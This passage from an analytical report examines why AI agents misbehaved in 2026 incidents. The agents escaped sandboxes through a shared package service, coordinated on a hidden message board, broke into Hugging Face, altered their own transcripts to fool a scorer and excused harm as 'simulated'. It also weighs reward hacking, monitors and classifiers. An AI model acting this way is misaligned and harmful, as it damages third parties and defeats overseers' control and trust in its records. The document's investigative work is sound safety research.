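Each comparison rules out a rival explanation. For instance, a general internet fashion for goblins would not have clustered so heavily in one personality. But when OpenAI published, it had not yet shown that a model trained after the fixes would stop mentioning goblins. It had removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. Even if a later model stopped mentioning them, some doubt about the cause would remain because OpenAI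 made both changes at once.

### What made Mythos 5 worse than its relatives?

Comparing models is harder than comparing prompts because two models can differ in thousands of training decisions. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had other models continue the original transcripts for one turn, so that only the model differed. When the continuations started at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of them, its successor Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them.

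In another transcript, from the internal research model, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the much older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. One turn from one transcript is a poor guide to how a model generally behaves. The comparison is also biased against the original models, because investigators chose these transcripts for those models' bad behavior.

Anthropic therefore also ran a simulated exercise from the beginning, with a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a stranger's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. With that many runs, chance can't explain the gap. However, each model met a somewhat different scene, because an AI auditor ran the simulation and actively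 tried to draw out bad behaviour.

One possible cause is the omission of a group of training tasks that Anthropic calls alignment environments. In a typical one, an obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early examples of these environments and one without. In its tests, the version without them behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers the omission a mistake and thinks it likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

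The two versions don't meet Mill's condition that the cases differ in only one respect. The second version also had updated rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and that penalty might itself teach a model to go ahead without asking.

Anthropic came closer in a later experiment. It went back to a *checkpoint* of Mythos 5, a copy saved partway through training, and trained a new branch from it with a broader set of alignment environments. It scored each model's biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the new branch about 2.8. The new branch improved on the checkpoint by roughly twice as much as the released model did.

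This is good evidence that such environments reduce biased reasoning, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's original decision, because the new branch had a broader set of them than the rejected version did. Anthropic also trained only one branch of each kind. Running many tests on a model makes its score more precise, but does not measure how different the score would have been if Anthropic had trained the same branch again.

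### Why there is still no definitive root cause

Anthropic was explaining biased reasoning, but its own figures, compared side by side, suggest that biased reasoning may not be what made Mythos 5 so much more harmful. The last column gives the share of episodes, in certain computer-use tasks late in training, in which the model excused a risky or dishonest act because its surroundings were simulated.

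| Model | Simulated runs with a severely harmful act | Average biased-reasoning score | Risky acts excused as "simulated" in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | About 4.6 | 0.074% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | About 4.1 | 0.14% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | About 1.7 | 0.21% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | About 1.6 | 0.022% |

Opus 4.8 reasoned with slightly more bias than Mythos 5 but did severe harm less than half as often. Opus 5 made more of these excuses late in training than Mythos 5 did, but it also did much less harm. So neither biased reasoning nor excuses late in training can explain by itself why Mythos 5 did more harm. Mythos 5 made such excuses in 0.65% of these episodes early in its training, which may have had a lasting effect, but Anthropic gives no early figures for the other models.

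The explanation based on missing alignment environments has a similar weakness. Anthropic had only early versions of a few of these environments when it trained Mythos 5, so older models were presumably trained without them too, yet Opus 4.6 committed severe harm in only 21% of runs. Their absence may help explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than its successors, but something else must explain why it behaved worse than its predecessors.

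Anthropic also checked whether training had directly rewarded biased reasoning. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. The rate would have risen if training had consistently encouraged such reasoning, so Anthropic inferred that it had not. That seems right for the average task, though a few badly designed tasks could have rewarded biased reasoning while the rest discouraged it.

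Another experiment added a suspected cause instead of removing one. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that allowed *reward hacking*, meaning that a model could earn the reward without doing the task as intended. In a simplified simulation of July's attack on Hugging Face, the resulting model attacked in 38% of runs, while Anthropic's eight production models never did.

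The best available comparison is with the model's own starting checkpoint, which differs only in lacking the added training and never made an unauthorised attack in the team's simulations. A branch with the same amount of training on sound environments would be better, because more training of any kind might make a model more stubborn. The experiment shows that heavy reward hacking can be enough to produce such attacks.

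The Hugging Face simulation doesn't show that reward hacking produced the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked Hugging Face in it. Mythos 5 also reasoned differently from the deliberately trained model, which attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In the simulated hacking task, Mythos 5 did severe harm only when it had persuaded itself that the systems or the people were fake.

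The versions also differed in how much exposure they had to flawed training environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review that spring flagged just over a tenth of the environments in the company's normal mix, for problems that included broken tasks as well as reward hacking. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a "plausible risk factor" for the summer's incidents, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

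### Removing training data, or tracing its influence

The direct way to test whether particular training data caused a failure is to retrain the model without that data. If the failure disappears, the data made the difference, provided that nothing else changed and that a second run with the data would have failed again. Fully retraining a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, and because results vary randomly between runs, one run with the data and one without may not be enough.

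Resuming from a checkpoint takes much less computation than retraining from scratch. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It discarded three days of training, repaired the environments and resumed from a copy saved before the behavior appeared. A rollback during training works only if somebody notices the problem early. If the cause lies in the first weeks, the developer has to repeat nearly all of the training.

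Investigators also have to know what to remove. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, chrisg777 summarises an Anthropic experiment in which researchers filtered out the reward-hacking examples before training a model on the rest. The model still became misaligned, though slightly less so. Filtering out another 1% of examples, which only mentioned the word "hack", reduced the misalignment further. The remaining examples evidently still carried some trace of the cheating. An investigator who removed only the obvious examples and saw little change might wrongly conclude that they hadn't contributed to the misalignment.

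*Training-data attribution* tries to estimate the effect of removing training data without retraining the model. The best-known technique, the *influence function*, looks at how each training example changed the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. It then calculates how slightly reducing that change would affect the output in question, and ranks the examples accordingly. Doing this for every example takes roughly as much computation as another pass through the training data, although researchers can reuse much of the work for later questions. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the technique in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

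Accuracy has been a bigger obstacle than scale. The proper way to check a prediction about the effect of removing data is to remove the data, retrain the model, and compare the results. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, who introduced a method called MAGIC in 2025, noted that earlier estimates for large neural networks often correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. Their own predictions were nearly perfect, but they tested much smaller models than today's leading ones, and their method has to work backwards through the entire training run.

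Also in 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google traced an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers back to passages in 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The most influential passages often did not state the fact, and ordinary keyword search was better at finding those that did. This may accurately reflect how models learn, but it makes the results hard for a person to check. DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark of attribution methods for language models, found that no method was best at every task and that simple baselines sometimes performed about as well as sophisticated methods. An attribution score can therefore justify running an experiment, but for now it is a poor substitute for one.

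The failures in this section are also difficult to attribute because most of the suspected causes lie in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards. Attribution methods usually assume a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own, so removing one task changes what it later writes and learns from. In 2025, Yuzheng Hu and colleagues proposed attributing behaviour only to the most recent round of training. That could help catch a bad environment during training, but it does not trace a finished model's behaviour back through thousands of rounds.

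Anthropic could learn more about Mythos 5 from a small experiment. Of the two versions it trained, one had only the alignment environments and the other had only the penalty for unnecessary questions. Anthropic could train two more branches from the same checkpoint, one with both features and one with neither. If it repeated each of the four training runs a few times, it could tell how much of the difference between the original versions came from the environments, how much came from the penalty, and whether either mattered mainly when combined with the other.

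## Why no safeguard stopped the failure

A full explanation of why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models would not explain why nothing stopped it. To explain that, an investigator has to cite events that did not happen, and far too many such events could have prevented the loss. The shop would have kept its records if its cloud provider had asked for confirmation, if the backup had run, if the engineer had woken at three in the morning and checked on the agent, or if a power cut had switched the agent off.

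Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a gardener who promises to water someone's flowers but doesn't, and the flowers die. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen of England had, so under the but-for test both omissions caused their death. Helen Beebee argued in 2004 that absences are never causes, though we can still mention them in causal explanations. Sarah McGrath proposed in 2005 that an absence is a cause only if the missing event would *normally* have prevented the harm, which makes the gardener's omission a cause but not the Queen's.

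Investigators can use the foil to get much the same result without deciding what absences are. If the shop had promised its customers a tested backup every night, the foil is a night when it kept that promise, and the sleeping engineer is no longer part of the explanation. If it had promised nothing, investigators can compare what happened that night with the shop's own plan, or with what similar shops normally do.

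An investigator who looks only for broken duties, plans and customs will miss a safeguard that nobody had thought to require. Suppose that no law or contract mentioned access keys, the shop had no policy on them, and every other shop also gave its agents keys with full access. A limited key would still have saved the records, but this investigator would never consider it and might conclude that every safeguard worked as intended. The better foil here is a safeguard that somebody could reasonably have put in place at the time. The lack of any rule requiring it is itself a finding.

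### Asking the same question of every control

Nancy Leveson's accident analysis method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), is a systematic way to do this. The investigator first lists the constraints that should have kept the system safe, such as "test agents must not reach the internet". She then draws the *control structure*, which shows who or what enforced each constraint, what they could do about a violation, and what information reached them. For each controller, human or machine, she asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense given the information it had. Finally, she looks for faults across the whole structure, such as a warning that reached one team but not another, and recommends changes.

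In CAST, each safety constraint supplies a foil for the why-question, namely the case in which the control held. The control-structure diagram can also reveal a constraint that everyone relied on but nothing enforced, which a list of failed barriers would omit. CAST is less useful for ranking its findings because it has no built-in test of whether a better control would have prevented the loss. The investigator still has to ask that but-for question about each finding.

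### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's agents ended up breaking into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

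The makers of the test had accidentally included some impossible tasks, in which nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered one another through a shared service that supplied them with software packages. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

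Hugging Face concluded that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think clues about the scoring mattered more. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

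The attack had a long run-up, which OpenAI set out in a technical report in August.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other notes and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed both |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the agents and their message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
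| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded the package service, which they by then controlled | Rebuilt the service, closed the route they had used to take control, and restarted the tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new board | No reported response |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response |
| July 16 and 17 | Were still active inside OpenAI's systems | Read Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
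| July 19 and 20 | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Received an alert, stopped the tests, and connected the agents to Hugging Face |

### Why each barrier failed rather than held

The choice of tasks was the earliest control. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one the models had solved. Impossibility may not be the whole reason. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board, and an agent with a solvable task can finish early, which leaves it less time to join.

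An agent with an acceptable way to report that its task looks impossible is a more useful foil than leaving out the 198 tasks. OpenAI could have left them out, since it had the results, but a company needs unsolved tasks to find out whether a new model can do what older ones couldn't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, describes the 198 tasks as difficult tasks "without a safe exit".

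Nothing enforced the isolation between agents, so it would be misleading to say that this barrier broke. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they all used the same package service, and as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, its makers had not designed it to stop users from communicating. In May the agents left their notes using credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

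OpenAI had network controls between the agents and the internet, and they blocked at least one agent's direct attempt to get out. But the package service had its own internet connection and previously unknown flaws, and the agents got out through it. OpenAI had treated the service as a way to reduce outside access, because agents that fetched packages from it did not have to contact public sites themselves.

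It is harder to explain what people did with the warnings. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, responders knew that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network. Why did on-call staff let the run continue rather than stop it? An investigator using CAST would ask what they thought was happening and what they were allowed to do about it. OpenAI has published neither. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no employee reasoning, and that is a serious gap for this question.

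Stopping the run might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI took the whole package service offline on July 5, and a few days later agents reached the internet again by another route. To prevent the attack, somebody probably had to work out, before restarting the tests, *why* agents kept breaking into the service. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant, although one team had seen such activity in May and responders had identified the board in June.

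They treated the episode as a security incident, closing a hole and removing credentials. That is a sensible response to a human intruder, who may then go elsewhere, but these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI started more of them two days later. OpenAI has since acknowledged, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it at first understood even the Hugging Face breach primarily as a security issue.

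OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary that month it wrote that they "should have". "Should" implies that the company failed to meet a standard, not only that an earlier response was possible, and is closer to what California alleges in its lawsuit. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run. The on-call staff may not have broken any rule in June if no clear one existed then.

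Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. One stolen credential also gave administrator access to several internal systems, because someone had mistakenly given a shared account too many permissions.

The main intrusion took place on a weekend. The agents gained administrator access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on a Hugging Face server, so an alert that waited until Monday would have come too late to prevent this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among the company's repairs that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". That suggests slower weekend alerts were part of the problem, though the company does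 not say so.

Luck played a large part in OpenAI's discovery of the attack. The agents triggered the July 19 alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, an attack that played no part in the Hugging Face breach. By then they could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of the breach only from Hugging Face, which had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

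### Would monitoring have given a day's warning?

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company states that the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Several things support this. OpenAI later ran its monitors on the agents' saved reasoning and found the monitors "very effective". The agents were also open about what they were doing. One wrote that they were attacking a third party with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope". The timing also allows for it, because the agents set up the July board about two and a half days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

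But this comparison uses the August monitor. OpenAI had improved its monitors for the review, with hindsight from the investigation, specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had the same weakness because it used later software. If the question is whether OpenAI should have extended its monitoring to these tests, the right foil is the monitor that existed in early July.

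OpenAI also gives no rate of false alarms, which could be high in a test where every agent is supposed to be hacking something. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would get 200 false alarms at a time when perhaps 50 agents had found the board. METR's investigation did not extend to confirming OpenAI's claims. Somebody could test this claim by running the July monitor over the records of the whole evaluation, including the agents that behaved, and asking staff who don't know the outcome which alerts they would act on.

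Monitoring alone might not have prevented the breach, because someone still has to act on an alert. People received an alert on June 27, and the run continued. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With that rule, a day's warning would probably have prevented the breach.

OpenAI also tested some of the protections it gives its customers. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by as much as a factor of 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. That is an excellent result for a single agent but less reassuring for a crowd, because a hundredfold cut in 700 attackers still leaves about seven, and one agent that finds a way in can tell the rest. Wijk and colleagues found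 that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. But if fewer agents had started attacking, a crowd might never have formed. Only a test with many agents running together could show whether that is true.

### Anthropic's test of its own safeguards

Anthropic tried a similar exercise on the three break-ins it had analysed in depth, applying safeguards that its products have but its cybersecurity tests lack.

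The *cyber classifiers*, filters that block potentially dangerous hacking, would have blocked all three incidents, but only by stopping the tests themselves. They reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before the models had done anything wrong. When Anthropic showed them only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic therefore leaves the classifiers off for such tests, as is standard, so their absence would not count as a failure under either the plan or normal practice.

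When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters were also too blunt to distinguish them from attackers. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), and the team switched to an open Chinese model.

Anthropic's *auto-mode classifier* is more selective. It checks each action a coding agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. The agent can then try something else.

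| Model in the incident | Actions the classifier would have denied | What the model did after a denial, in a few replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried something similar, which the classifier denied again |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have dealt with the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents but not reliably with the internal model's. The percentages are the rates at which the classifier denies actions, not the chances of preventing harm. The internal model tended to give up after one denial, so even a 7% rate could have stopped it eventually. But if each action had an independent 7% chance of being denied, the first ten would all go through about half the time, and ten actions can do a lot of damage. At 66%, the classifier would almost certainly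 have denied one of the first few actions.

Another monitor, which reviews records after the event, would probably have missed one of the three incidents. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment. It reports that they catch these behaviours reliably, but gives no figures. Anthropic already knew what to look for when it built them, as OpenAI did with its August monitor.

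### This incident and the next one

After an incident, a company will usually present a list of repairs. A regulator needs to know whether each repair would have prevented that incident and whether it would prevent a future variant with a different flaw, task or model.

OpenAI's rebuild of the package service in early July shows how much the answers can differ. The rebuild closed the route agents had used to take control of the service in June, and three attempts to reach outside addresses soon afterwards failed. But just after midnight on July 8, at most about a day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Someone who judged the repair on July 7 by whether it would have stopped June's events could have approved it.

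The August repairs are much broader. OpenAI now runs high-risk code in virtual machines, with separate network controls around each one and around the whole cluster, so that no single flaw should be enough for an escape. If these controls work as described, they would very likely have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. They would help less in a test that needs the internet, like the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. Safety in such a test depends more on the model's own restraint and on monitoring.

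OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken. This addresses the reason the agents started to cheat, so it should also help with flaws that nobody has found yet. How much it will help is uncertain, because a model may learn to recognise the broken tasks it trained on and still push too hard on a task that is merely difficult.

Anthropic's tests of newer models show why one variant is not enough. One set of simulated coding tasks had nothing to do with hacking, but a model could complete them only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. In the simulated hacking exercise, however, Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in a third of runs. A regulator who saw only the coding results might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had solved the problem by the time it trained Mythos 5.1.

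Whether a repair would have prevented the incident has a fairly definite answer, which a company can come close to by replaying the records with the repair in place. To ask whether the repair would prevent the next incident, somebody must first decide which variants count. A regulator could name a range of them in advance, such as different flaws, solvable and unsolvable tasks, and one agent or a thousand, and have an outside tester choose the actual cases after the company has finished its repairs. The tests would give a failure rate for that range but no guarantee outside it.

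A regulator can also require the safeguards that pass, so that someone can be held responsible if they are missing next time. There is little agreement yet on what to require. Security experts quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) think OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

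## What records and access investigators get

Anyone testing a repair against a past incident needs enough records to rerun the incident. Companies vary widely in how much they keep, and what they keep determines which contrastive questions outsiders can answer later. The shop's deletion illustrates three levels of evidence.

| Level | What the investigator would have | A question it opens |
|---|---|---|
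| A log | The transcript, and the records of the database and the access key | Why did the deletion go through rather than run into a block? |
| A preserved state | The same model version and settings, the full text the agent had in front of it, and the files and tool results as they were that night | Why did the agent delete the database rather than ask first? |
| Access to training | The training data and rewards, copies of the model saved partway through, and enough computing power to train variants | Why did the new version skip the check that last month's version made? |

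Investigators can answer the first question from a log alone, because ordinary software follows fixed rules and anyone can look up what the key permitted. They can learn much less from it about why the model acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Nobody can tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a trusted user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might suggest an answer, but investigators would have to replay the incident to test it.

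If the developer has also preserved last month's model, an investigator can give both versions the same input and confirm that the version made the difference. The investigator needs the third level to find out what in the training made the difference.

Investigators need more than a good transcript to replay an incident. Ezell and colleagues list the exact versions of the model and the software around it, the settings and random seeds, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. A shopping agent's transcript may show that it pressed "buy" but not what was already in the cart. Repairs can also destroy evidence. If the shop's engineer corrects the settings file before anybody copies it, the restarted agent will probably delete the test copy, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the original deletion was a fluke.

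### What the law makes companies keep

None of the main laws on AI incidents and car crashes expressly requires a company to keep enough for a replay.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | From December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs | At least six months |
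| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Since August 2, 2026 on paper, but it has no high-risk systems to cover until the dates above | Providers must report and investigate serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must document and report serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
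| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| US crash-reporting order | Since June 2021, amended in 2025 | Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Five days for the most serious |
| US rule on event data recorders | Since 2012 | Recorders in cars must store speed, braking and similar data | The last five seconds before a crash, which a 2024 amendment extends to 20 |

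Article 12 defines the EU's logs mostly by their purpose, such as identifying risks and monitoring how a system operates. A bank might comply by logging only times, scores and decisions, which would not be enough to rerun an application. The article gives specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match. This protects the privacy of everyone the system did not match, but it can leave out the foil. A man whom the police stopped by mistake may want to know why the system matched him rather than the person beside him, and the log need not contain the other person's face.

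Six months is also short for someone who doesn't yet know she has a complaint. If a job applicant takes seven months to suspect discrimination, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required the employer to keep it.

Article 73 mainly gives authorities a narrative, but it also forbids the provider, before informing them, from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. None of these rules comes closer to protecting a preserved state. Article 74 goes further towards the third level by giving authorities access to the data sets used to develop a high-risk system, but it does not oblige the provider to train variants for the authorities.

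For the most powerful general-purpose models, the details are in a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft that called for a root cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". The final code, from July 2025, also calls for both. Signatories agree to keep what they gather about an incident for at least five years, but this doesn't help investigators who need records the company never gathered.

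SB 53 requires less. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if somebody is hurt, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of these thresholds. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' conduct fits this clause. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

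The American rules for cars cover two kinds of record, a written crash report and data from a recorder. The report includes a narrative and the software version, and the company can ask the regulator to withhold both from the public. The recorder can show that a car did not brake, but it does not have to store camera footage, and without that footage investigators cannot rerun the driving software on the crash. Uber was able to run later software on the Tempe crash because its test car had stored far more data than the rules required.

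### The Commission's questions

The European Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is the first serious test of its new powers over general-purpose models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

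As of December 6, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which quotes the spokesperson, also reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU, and that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

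The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption may also fit GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI had already released it. Wijk and colleagues found that about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on that model and about 95% ran on an unreleased research model.

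So far, the inquiry has produced documents. These can show whether a company had a procedure and followed it, which is much of what a regulator checking compliance needs. In some circumstances, Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model directly, through an interface or other technical means. That could make replays possible, but only if the Act covers the model and the company preserved the files and tool results needed for the replay.

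### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation at OpenAI is a good test of how much access outsiders can get without a law to compel it. In July, shortly before starting, METR published a list of what such an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which has two groups of questions. The first covers the misbehaviour, including which models took part, how their reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The second covers root causes, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

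| What METR wants | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar incidents | Nothing: the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
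| Tests that remove parts of the training data | Nothing, for the same reason |

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled the first group on METR's list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how the behaviour arose, or OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs.

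OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records came from July 7 or later. OpenAI had replaced its package service on July 6, which erased the earlier message board, and Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before then. The agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure fell outside the period. The investigators could therefore examine why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI did not stop them in June.

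Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, Wijk and colleagues checked how much this set was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six, then repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

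OpenAI had preferred to continue with the smaller set because assembling a complete one would take substantial time. After the check, it collected almost 1,200 transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time, Wijk and colleagues could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the board's activity between July 7 and July 13. Any investigator who depends on a company's selection of records could use the same check.

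Even the larger set lacks a foil, because it covers only agents that found the message board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. To learn why these agents found the board when others with the same task did not, an investigator would also need transcripts from the others.

Access was good at the first level of evidence but poor at the second, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could not restart one of those agents just before it joined the attack, offer it an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task, and count how often it still joined. METR could therefore report the reasons the agents wrote down, but could not test whether the agents would have acted differently without those reasons.

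Restricting a model that had just led an attack is a reasonable precaution. But encryption preserves the model, so OpenAI could still allow a replay later. Investigators could run the model in a sealed environment with invented tool results, as Anthropic did for its own incidents.

### Records the agents had altered

AI agents can alter the logs that investigators usually treat as neutral evidence. At OpenAI, agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts to fool a test's scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, or at least 96 transcripts.

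All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, so these probably did not change the account of the attack. They say they cannot rule out more skilful alterations, which would be harder to find. They learned of the successful alterations only on their third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the later search also overlooked some cases. The message board records were also vulnerable because OpenAI copied them on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored them.

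Sidhu and colleagues recommend *tamper-evident* records, which make unauthorised changes detectable. One common method adds to each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. This proves that nobody changed the log afterwards, but not that an entry was true when the system wrote it, so investigators need a second record that the agent could not reach. Hugging Face's own logs provided one in this case, and the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them. Somebody could compare the two sets of records action by action where they overlap.

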